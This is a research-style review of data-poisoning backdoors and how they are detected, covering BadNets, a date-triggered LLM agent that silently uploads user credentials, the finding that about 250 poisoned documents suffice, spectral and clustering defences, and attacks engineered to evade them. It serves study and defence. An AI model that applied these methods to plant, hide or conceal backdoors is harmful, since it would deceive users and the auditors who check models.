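# Do Backdoors Installed by Poisoned Data Have the Stealth That Cryptography Can Give?

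## Backdoors, the ways to install them, and three meanings of stealth

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input meets a secret condition. On all other inputs the model does its ordinary job, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor, because testers who don't know the condition won't think to include inputs that meet it. The problem has grown with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes) for anyone to download and run. A government or company that downloads such a model can inspect every weight, but cryptographers have proved that, for some backdoors, no efficient test can tell from the weights whether the developer left one. Most practical backdoors, however, come from poisoning, which means training the model on doctored examples, and it is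 not at all obvious that the proofs apply to them.

### One backdoor in images, one in a language model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier and accepts it if it scores well on images held back for checking. As the dishonest firm, they took a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs and pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop signs. They labelled those copies as speed-limit signs and trained a standard detector on the mixture. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, so the customer would have accepted it. It also classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector classified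 it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, which is an input, or part of one, that meets the secret condition. The wrong label is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, here 90.3%. The trigger rule is the function that determines whether an input is a trigger. Gu and colleagues wrote it as a function P that equals 1 for an input with the trigger and 0 for any other. Their attacker wants a model that meets the customer's accuracy target on clean data but, wherever P(x) = 1, gives an output that the attacker has chosen and that differs from the honest model's.

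When the trigger is a yellow square, the rule is hardly more than the trigger itself. Other rules allow endless triggers, such as every sentence in a certain writing style. Kaneko (2026) calls the rule a "verifier" and points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that blocking triggers one at a time fails against a rule with endless triggers, because the attacker can always make another.

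In language models, the trigger can be as ordinary as a date. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used two open-weight models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, that act as software agents, carrying out a user's requests by issuing commands on a computer. They generated about 9,000 conversations and made two training examples from each. The clean copy had a system date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and an extra command that sent the user's credentials to outside storage. The agent's reply to the user was unchanged, so it never mentioned the upload. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on this smaller dataset. On 1,000 new requests dated 2026, each of the six resulting agents issued the extra command at least 99.6% of the time. On the same requests with earlier dates, the rate was at most 0.6%. This low rate matters as much as the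 success rate, because a model that leaked credentials on every request would also have a perfect attack success rate, but that would be an obvious fault rather than a backdoor.

### Four installation channels

The installation channel is the route by which the trigger rule gets into the model. In both cases above, the channel was poisoned data. The attacker supplies examples, and ordinary training on them installs the rule without anyone editing the weights by hand.

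A subtler way to install a backdoor is to tamper with the random numbers that training starts from. A dishonest developer can draw them from a doctored source that looks random to everyone without the secret key. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable, and Kaneko assigns their proof to this method.

A developer can also edit the weights directly after training. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the yellow square was present, and they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by a constant. They wanted the backdoor to survive when a later user retrained the network on Swedish signs. Without the edit, the retrained network got 74.9% of clean images right and 61.6% of images with the square. With the weights multiplied by 20, the figures were 68.3% and 45.1%, so the attack was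 stronger but clean accuracy was lower. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports similar sparse edits, made after training, in 18 published language models from 14 architecture families, with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters.

The last channel is an added component, a separate network that recognises the trigger and swaps in the payload. Gu and colleagues considered this the ideal attack and ruled it out only because their customer fixed the architecture in advance. A developer who publishes its own architecture doesn't have this constraint, though people who inspect the design may ask what the extra branch is for. The component can also sit outside the model, on a remote server that the model consults.

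Kaneko further distinguishes poisoning in which the rule enters only through the examples' labels from poisoning in which the attacker has also optimised the inputs against the rule. His results cover the labels-only kind.

### Outsiders and developers

The channels available to an attacker depend on whether the attacker runs the training. An outsider can only slip examples into data that somebody else will collect. The outsider does not know which examples will survive filtering, cannot choose the training settings, and cannot check the finished model before release. A developer can use all four channels and test the backdoor as often as it likes.

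An outsider needs to know how many poisoned examples it takes to install a backdoor. Earlier work counted them as a percentage of the training data, but for a large model even 0.1% of the training text is an impractical amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, and repeated the two smaller sizes with half and with double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

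Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write sensibly until the trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of a model's output (roughly, how improbable the text is) with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable degradation.

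A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, with rises above 200 by the end of training. This held even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text of a 13-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones.

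Gibberish is about the simplest possible payload, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through after pretraining. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Also, 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. In 161 fine-tuning runs with a credential-stealing payload, Pallakonda and colleagues found that no backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, while success became common from about 1,000. They agree with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters and their percentage of the training data does not. Luck also mattered a good deal near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss but attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

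None of this is much of an obstacle for a developer. It can add as many poisoned examples as it wants, discard a training run in which the backdoor fails, and add the poison after safety training so that the backdoor isn't removed. Needing so few poisoned documents also helps a developer hide them. Even an auditor who somehow obtained the training text of the largest models in the experiment would have to find 250 documents in 260 billion tokens.

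### Would a state-directed developer use poison?

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the US government calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to help evaluate the risks of adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". The quoted passage does not specify how such backdoors would be installed.

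In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge nation-states the most likely attackers and poisoned training data the primary route. They rank direct weight changes lower because such changes leave clear forensic signatures. But they consider states that attack American companies from outside. In their report's opening scenario, Chinese operatives seed public code repositories with text that an American firm then feeds to its coding model. The signatures they describe also come from crude tampering, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, which a company would notice by comparing the model with its own saved checkpoints. When the developer is itself the suspect, it controls those checkpoints. The ranking therefore applies only partly to a model that a state releases itself.

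The case for suspecting the developers rests on law and motive. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and warns that anyone building on a Chinese base model inherits any deliberate backdoors it might contain. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a tool of statecraft. This establishes that the state has leverage over developers, but not that any of them has planted a backdoor. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) summarizes five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models. It lists findings of security vulnerabilities, weak safeguards and ideological alignment with the Party, but no planted backdoor.

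The claim that a state-directed developer would choose poisoning is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one. Poisoning takes little effort. A thousand or so examples and standard fine-tuning tools were enough to make the credential thief, without any cryptography. Poisoning also works on any architecture, because the examples go through whatever training the developer would run anyway. It is deniable too, because a developer caught with a poisoned model can claim that the poisoned text came from the internet and point to cases where this happened. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a lone security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text later let users bypass the model's safeguards.

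The argument from architecture is weaker than it looks, since direct weight edits also work across architectures. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* covers state-space and recurrent models as well as transformers. A state also employs cryptographers, so it might choose a harder method over poisoning if that method hid the backdoor much better.

### What an auditor may hold

How well any backdoor hides depends on what the person looking for it has to work with.

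| Asset | What the auditor can do with it | For a released foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Search for poisoned examples | Usually missing |
| Triggered examples | Work out the trigger rule from known cases | Usually missing |
| Weights (white-box access) | Inspect activations, compute gradients, run any input | In hand if the model is open-weight |
| Reference model | Compare the suspect with a trusted model | Sometimes in hand, and not always to be trusted |
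| Queries only (black-box access) | Send inputs and read outputs | In hand |

The first two rows determine whether an auditor can use some detection methods. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for poisoned training examples whose latent representations (the vectors of a model's internal activations) differ from those of clean examples, so an auditor without training examples cannot use it. Triggered examples are also scarce. Kaneko says that in practice they come from red teams, who attack a model to test it, or from investigations after an incident, and he grants that white-box access does not by itself supply representative ones. An auditor checking a model before deployment has no incident to draw them from.

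A reference model is usually the base checkpoint from which the developer fine-tuned the suspect model. If the base came from a third party, comparing the two can be informative. If the same developer trained both, the base may also carry the backdoor, and the comparison would not reveal it. One of the methods that Pallakonda and colleagues used to detect backdoors in their own agents requires more than a base checkpoint, because the auditor must train a clean model by the suspect model's recipe, which a foreign developer has no duty to disclose.

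### Three claims that go by the name of stealth

Authors who call a backdoor stealthy may mean that it evades named detectors. They run a list of published defences against it, and the defences fail. This experimental claim covers only the defences tested. It is stronger when the attack is adaptive, meaning that its designer knew the defence and built the attack to evade it, but it still does not cover detectors invented later. A backdoor can also evade one detector and be caught by another. Alignment benchmarks did not separate the date-triggered agents from clean models, but sampling the agents' outputs at high randomness revealed the backdoor. This sampling requires only the published weights and a way to recognise a bad command.

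A second claim is that the trigger rule resists reconstruction. The auditor receives inputs marked as triggers or non-triggers and must produce a rule V′ that agrees with the true rule V on nearly all inputs. Kaneko defines resistance for a fixed error level ε below one half. The attacker must be able to install V efficiently, while every efficient auditor, given any feasible number of marked examples, has only a negligible probability of producing a V′ with Pr[V′(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε. ("Efficient" means in a time that grows as a polynomial in the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the secret key; "negligible" means shrinking faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter.) He distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, removing it, and eliciting a single trigger. Trigger inversion, the search for an input that sets off a suspected backdoor,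 may elicit a single trigger without revealing the whole rule.

The third claim, and the one that cryptographers prove, is that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from an honest one. Training involves chance, so honest training yields a distribution of possible models, and so does backdoored training. Let A be any test that takes a model and answers 1 for "suspect". The backdoor is computationally undetectable if, for every efficient A,

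|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]|

is negligible. It is statistically undetectable if the two distributions nearly coincide, in which case even unlimited computation barely helps. Either property can hold against an auditor with queries only and fail against one with the weights. Because the definition covers every efficient test, including those that nobody has thought of, no pile of failed detectors can establish it. That takes a proof, and the proof will rest on assumptions.

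A backdoor can have one of these properties without another. For example, a model might send each input to a remote server that decides whether to activate the backdoor. Anyone who reads the code can see that something is wrong, but an auditor will never reconstruct the server's rule if that rule is hard to learn from examples. Another backdoor might be triggered by a random passphrase of twelve characters, drawn from an alphabet of 64. An auditor with three triggered prompts would quickly spot the string they share, while one who could only query the model would face 64¹², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, candidates. An auditor with the weights may be able to do much better than guess, because the weights must contain some mechanism that detects the passphrase.

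## Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the traces reported in 2018

In 2018 two research groups reported that poisoning leaves a trace inside the model. When they ran the training examples back through a poisoned network, the latent representations of the poisoned examples stood apart from those of clean examples with the same label. Both groups wanted to help people who train models on data from possibly hostile sources find and remove the poisoned examples.

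### Why the trigger stands out inside the network

In *BadNets*, a doctored stop sign has a yellow square on it and the label "speed limit". Nearly everything in the picture predicts "stop", because the red octagon appears in thousands of other images with that label. Only the square predicts "speed limit", so the network can fit such examples by giving the square enough weight to override the octagon.

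*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) attributes the trace to the way a classifier's layers strengthen whatever helps to predict the label, since the trigger alone predicts it very well. One altered pixel is hard to detect among the ordinary differences between photographs, and the paper's test found nothing in the raw images. In the later layers, where training had strengthened the signal, the poisoned images separated from the clean ones.

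Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, put more weight on the parts of the image outside the trigger. The network gives a real speed-limit sign and a doctored stop sign the same label for different reasons, since it recognises speed-limit features in one and stop-sign features plus a trigger in the other. It must also still distinguish clean stop signs from clean speed-limit signs, so it can't represent the two kinds of sign identically. In their plots of handwritten digits, the poisoned examples lay close to clean examples of the digit they actually showed.

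A later experiment suggests that, at least in simple backdoors, the label a network gives a triggered image depends mostly on the trigger, not the rest of the image. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned 0.5% of a traffic-sign dataset, using 200 images that all came from one class. The network then gave the attacker's label to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. When the team pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to no class, the network gave that label to at least 98.7% of them.

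### The spectral filter, step by step

Tran and colleagues turned the trace into a filter for training data:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Take one class at a time. Run each of its n training examples xᵢ through the network and record its representation R(xᵢ) in a late layer.
3. Compute the average representation R̂ of the class and subtract it from each vector.
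4. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
5. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that could be present. After doing this for every class, retrain the network from a fresh random start.

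The defender has to guess in advance how many examples are poisoned, and the factor of 1.5 allows for clean examples that happen to score high. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images will delete 375 from every class, including classes the attacker never touched. The filter would do the same to a clean dataset, so its deletions don't show whether anyone poisoned the data.

### How far apart the groups must be

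The filter depends on v pointing from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. Suppose a class is a mixture of clean representations with mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, and a share ε of poisoned ones with mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W. (A covariance matrix records how much a set of vectors varies in each direction.) Let Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The covariance of the mixture is then

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

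The last term exists only because the two groups have different centres, and it adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between them. If that is large compared with the variation within each group, the direction of greatest variance must roughly align with that line, and the scores will separate the groups.

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this is bound to happen. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let ε be below one half. If

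‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off along v has fewer than a share ε of the clean examples beyond it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples short of it.

For ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 6σ²/0.05 = 120σ², so the two means must lie almost 11 standard deviations apart. The poison then adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ² of variance along the line between the means, where the variance within each group is at most σ². A defender who knew the right cut-off would catch over 95% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flag under 5% of the clean ones. This version of the result assumes complete knowledge of both distributions. For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues require 10σ²/ε, or 200σ² here.

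The squared distance that the guarantee requires grows as the poisoned share shrinks, and at 1% poison it is 600σ². If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, the same 250 examples may work just as well in a dataset ten times larger, but the guarantee would require a squared distance ten times greater.

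### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They marked copies of images from one class with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, labelled them as another class, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set.

In two of these experiments, the poison increased the variation inside the target class. Adding marked planes to the bird class raised the top singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding marked cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The second singular value rose far less, from 1,116 to 1,207 for the birds and from 892 to 1,031 for the cats, as one would expect if the poison varies mainly in a single direction.

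In 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images each, the attack success rate ranged from 74.2% to 99.8%, and the networks still classified 92% to 93% of clean test photographs correctly. The filter then removed all 250 poisoned images in half of the attacks. After retraining, the networks gave triggered images the attacker's label at a rate within 1.5 percentage points of that for a network trained without poisoned images.

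Poisoned images were harder to remove when the backdoor was weaker. After the cleanup, 57 remained in the training set for the attack with a 74.2% success rate and 24 for one with 83.3%, but no more than one remained for any attack above 95%. This fits the idea that a network represents a trigger more strongly as it learns to rely on that trigger. Even with 57 poisoned images still in the data, the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2% of triggered images.

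The filter also seems to work when the proven condition does not hold. Poison moves the mean of a class by ε‖Δ‖, which was 6.2 for the birds. If a tenth of the class was poisoned (the share at which the backdoor took hold in this experiment), ‖Δ‖² was about 3,800. The clean birds' top singular value implies a σ² of about 285, so the condition requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least about 17,000. Yet in every attack with 500 poisoned images, the filter caught at least 493 of them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack that doesn't meet it isn't necessarily safe from the filter.

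The team tested whether a more varied class would hide the poison better. They merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets". In some runs they added marked cars to this class, and in others they put marked pets among the cars. At most six poisoned images got past the filter.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also trained a network on the suspect data and sorted its activations by class, but they split each class into two clusters. They first used independent component analysis to reduce each vector of activations from the last hidden layer to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in high dimensions. They then ran k-means with k = 2, which places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

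This procedure always returns two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests.

Exclusionary reclassification takes the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the examples left out. Most clean examples should get the label they have in the training data, while most poisoned examples should get the label of their true class, because the new network has never learned the trigger. The score is the number of examples that keep their training label divided by the number that get the most common other label, and a score below 1 suggests poison.

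The relative-size test needs no retraining. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, while in a poisoned class the smaller cluster's share of the data roughly matched the share that was poisoned. The last test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. A high score suggests the class contains two distinct groups.

| Test | Clean classes | Poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|
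| Exclusionary reclassification score | 3.5 to 315 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 30% to 47% | 9% to 29% |
| Silhouette score | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |

Only reclassification separated the ten pairs of classes by a wide margin. The tests of cluster size and silhouette score, which need no retraining, had the most trouble with a class of warning signs in which 30% of the examples were poisoned. Its smaller cluster held 29% of the class, close to the 30% in some clean classes, and its silhouette score was 0.09 with or without the poison. A defender who skips the retraining may therefore miss the most heavily poisoned class.

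With 10% of the data poisoned in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, clustering the activations distinguished poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. Activation clustering also made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review labelled as negative.

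However, all these experiments used large doses of poison, from 10% to 33% of a class. Chen and colleagues could not install a backdoor in the traffic sign model with 10% or less. Their results therefore do not cover the small doses that worked on CIFAR-10, and clustering turned out to have trouble with small doses.

### What SPECTRE and SCAn added

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested the spectral filter on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network as Tran and colleagues, but got much worse results. With 500 images marked by a single pixel, the filter cut the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter had deleted clean images and kept the poisoned ones. The trigger and pair of classes used in *SPECTRE* (trucks labelled as deer) may explain part of the gap between the two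 studies, and Tran and colleagues also had trouble with some of their weaker attacks.

Clustering did badly even with 500 images. The attack's success rate was still 82.0% after retraining, although Hayase and colleagues had told the defender which cluster to delete from. A 2021 survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, likewise notes that CIFAR-10 images with a single-pixel trigger separate poorly from clean ones in the network's representations.

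Hayase and colleagues traced the spectral filter's failure to the top singular vector, v. Clean photographs of deer vary much more in some directions than in others. If the poison stands out in a direction in which the clean photographs vary little, it adds too little to the total variance to change the direction of v, and the filter scores the images along a direction unrelated to the attack.

Their method, SPECTRE, rescales the data before looking for poison. The defender estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust estimator, which a small share of bad examples cannot distort much, and uses the estimates to whiten the representations. Whitening rescales the space so that the clean data varies equally in all directions, and any unusual variation that remains probably comes from the poison. Robust estimation needs far more examples than dimensions, but here there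 were only 5,000 images per class for 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE projects the data onto its top k singular directions before estimating.

It then scores each whitened vector h by

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1))

and Σ is the covariance of the whitened data. With α = 0 this is just the squared length of h divided by k. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the top direction alone, as in the original filter. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, a compromise that copes with poison spread over several directions. They chose k, and identified the class under attack, by looking for the highest average score.

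In the test with 250 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the scoring alone found 131 of them. Whitening with the ordinary covariance raised this to 203, and whitening with the robust estimate raised it to 249. After retraining, the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time. SPECTRE also removed all 62 poisoned images in an attack where every image matched its label and the spectral filter had found none.

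Tang and colleagues studied a different weakness. An attacker can make a trigger work on only one class of images by adding cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to use the trigger and the rest of the picture together, so the poisoned examples look more like clean ones. On traffic signs, activation clustering set to catch 95% of attacked classes raised no false alarms against ordinary backdoors, but against these narrower ones it wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes. They say the spectral filter also fails, but give no figures.

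Their remedy, the statistical contamination analyser or SCAn, compares each class with all the others. It treats a representation as the sum of two parts, r = μ + e. The vector μ identifies the class, and e covers variation such as lighting or viewing angle, which SCAn assumes to be distributed alike in every class. The defender estimates this shared variation from a small set of trusted images. For each class, SCAn then fits one model with a single centre and another with two, and computes

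J = 2 log [P(data | two centres) / P(data | one centre)].

A class whose J lies far above the median for all classes probably contains two kinds of image under one label. In the traffic-sign test, SCAn caught 95% of attacked classes and wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean ones, with trusted images amounting to just 0.3% of the dataset. The assumption that classes share variation is plausible for faces and road signs, but less obviously so for classes that have little in common. Because the test looks for outliers among classes, an attacker can weaken it by poisoning many classes. When trusted images made up 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss attacked classes once there were eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class.

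### How much the settings matter

Later researchers applied the spectral filter, which had been used on photographs, to models that read program code. They usually copied their settings from earlier work, and they reported poor results. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) asked whether the settings caused those results.

They trained models to summarise Python functions in plain English. The payload was a fixed summary stating that the function loads safely from disk. They used three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code that does nothing, useless code generated with some randomness, and renamed variables chosen to suit each function. They tested each kind with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and without a defence the attack success rate was 100% in all nine scenarios. For each scenario they tried 28 versions of the filter,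 varying the number of singular directions used for scoring (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of the data deleted (10% or 15%).

With randomly generated code at a 5% poisoning rate, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best settings reduced it to 4.29%. For the fixed code at the same poisoning rate, the figures were 98.25% and 28.07%. Le and colleagues count six of nine scenarios in which the usual settings were not the best, but in one of those six, both the usual and the best settings cut the success rate to zero. In another, with randomly generated code at a 10% poisoning rate, even the best settings left it at 99.02%.

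The number of directions mattered most at low poisoning rates. At 1% poisoning, versions with ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, against 97.8% for versions with three or fewer. Le and colleagues also recommend few directions for heavier poisoning, but the evidence is weak. At 5% poisoning, the average success rates were 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many, each with a margin of error above 10 points.

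A defender probably couldn't find the best settings in practice. Le and colleagues found them by retraining the model after each version of the filter and testing it with the real trigger, which a defender doesn't have. They also looked for an easier way to choose settings. The share of poison removed, which earlier studies had relied on, had almost no value for predicting the attack's success at 5% and 10% poison. The share of the remaining data that is clean was a better guide, but to calculate it the defender must already know which examples are poisoned. A smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, used settings tuned to a known poison rate of 1%. These settings halved the attack success rate for two kinds of trigger but left it at 100% for the fixed code trigger.

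### The missing training set

The choice of settings rarely matters to an auditor of a released model, because all these methods sort a training set that the auditor normally lacks. Hayase and colleagues list the need for the poisoned training data as a limitation of SPECTRE.

The auditor could run other pictures through the network instead, but none of them will carry the trigger. In the covariance formula ε is then zero, so the term that separates the groups vanishes and only the ordinary variation of clean data remains. The network may still react strongly to the trigger, but the spectral signature appears only if the examples passed through the network include some triggered ones.

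A variant of SCAn partly avoids this problem because it doesn't need the training set. It starts from trusted images and checks new inputs one at a time as users submit them. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered inputs before it becomes reliable. It might therefore expose a trigger that is used often, but it works too late for an audit before deployment and offers little protection against an attacker who needs the backdoor only once.

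Asking the developer for the data would not settle the matter either. The 2018 methods assume an honest trainer who received bad data from somebody else. A suspect developer can remove the poisoned examples before handing over the dataset, and the auditor would have to retrain the model to check that the dataset produces the model's weights. Even a complete, unaltered copy would not be enough against an attacker who knew these methods, since later poisoning attacks removed the separation these methods rely on.

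## Poisoning attacks designed to remove the traces

The attackers in the 2018 experiments did not try to hide their traces inside the network. Later attackers designed the poisoned data, or the training itself, to evade the filters, and several removed most of the separation that the filters detect.

### Poison with correct labels and no visible trigger

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) presents an attack designed mainly to escape notice when a person inspects the training data. Someone looking through a dataset can spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, and the patch on the sign reveals the trigger. The paper's poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger, so the attacker can keep the trigger secret until using it on the trained model.

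The method relies on a common habit: people download a pretrained network and fine-tune it for their own task. The attacker can download the same network and compute the latent representation f(x) of any image x. Suppose the attacker wants slot machines with a patch on them to pass for terriers. The attacker takes a terrier image t and a patched slot machine s̃, and searches for a new image z that minimises

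‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖²

while no pixel of z differs from t by as much as 16 levels out of 255. A person sees a terrier, and the label says terrier, but the search has moved the image's latent representation towards that of a patched slot machine. When the victim trains the network's last layer on such images, the boundary between the two classes shifts, and many patched slot machines end up on the terrier side.

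Saha and colleagues tried this on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in each target class. The fine-tuned networks classified 98.2% of clean images correctly, but only 43.7% of patched ones. Ordinary poisoned images, which have wrong labels and a visible patch, did only slightly more damage, reducing accuracy on patched images to 42.4%.

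Saha and colleagues then ran the spectral filter, giving it an advantage by specifying which class held the poison. The filter deleted 135 images per pair. None of these were poisoned in eight of the ten pairs, and 8 and 55 were poisoned in the other two. Deleting 135 of the 900 images at random would remove 15 poisoned images on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. They attribute this to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean images. The zero counts also suggest that the poisoned images lay unusually close to the class average along the direction the filter scored, a regularity that some other filter might use.

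The attack weakens when the victim retrains more of the network. In a version built on an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images rose from 50.4% when the victim trained only the last layer to 64.6% when the victim trained the last three. Making the poison look innocent also helps only an outsider, since a developer whose training data nobody will see has no reason to disguise it.

### Attackers who control the training

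A developer can change what training optimises, which an outsider who plants data cannot do. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, used this freedom to attack the trace directly. Next to the classifier they trained a second network, the discriminator D, which receives the latent representation H(x) of an image and guesses whether the image has a trigger. The classifier itself learns to minimise

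L(f(x), y) − λ·L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)).

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, though above it was a representation. The label in the training data is y, and L is the usual penalty for misclassification. B(x) is 1 for triggered images and 0 for the rest, L_D is the discriminator's error, and λ sets how much that error counts. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's total loss falls when the discriminator's error rises. Training the two against each other pushes the representations of triggered and clean images closer together.

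Tan and Shokri trained two standard image networks, DenseNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, with a white square on 5% of the training images. With ordinary training, the spectral filter missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned images, and after retraining the attack succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. With the discriminator, the filter missed 47% to 69% of the poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 90% to 97% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the filter deleted almost half of the target class, so it found the poison about as often as random deletion would have.

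In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, Doan, Lao and Li (2021) trained the trigger as well as the classifier. A generator network adds faint noise, different for each image, and training alternates between the generator and the classifier. The noise has to make the classifier output the attacker's label and also keep the latent representations of triggered images distributed like those of clean ones.

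Doan and colleagues measured the gap between the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. The distance is hard to compute in hundreds of dimensions but easy along a line, where you only need to sort both sets of values and compare them in order. They therefore projected the clouds onto one line per class, taken from the weights of the output layer, and combined the results. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time, and the network still classified 94% of clean images correctly.

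The next table shows how well two-way clustering, the core of activation clustering, separated poisoned from clean images. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one.

| Network and data | Ordinary backdoor | Tan and Shokri | Doan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.271 | 0.014 |
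| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.642 | 0.101 |

Both attacks also withstood defences that do not sort training data. Tan and Shokri tested pruning, which switches off the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered images, and they gave the defender the real trigger. Against their VGG network on CIFAR-10, pruning removed the backdoor only once accuracy had fallen to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. They also defeated pruning more simply, by retraining a traffic-sign network so that the neurons carrying the backdoor had activations 100,000 times smaller. Because pruning ranks neurons by the size of this difference in activation, it switched off the useful neurons first.

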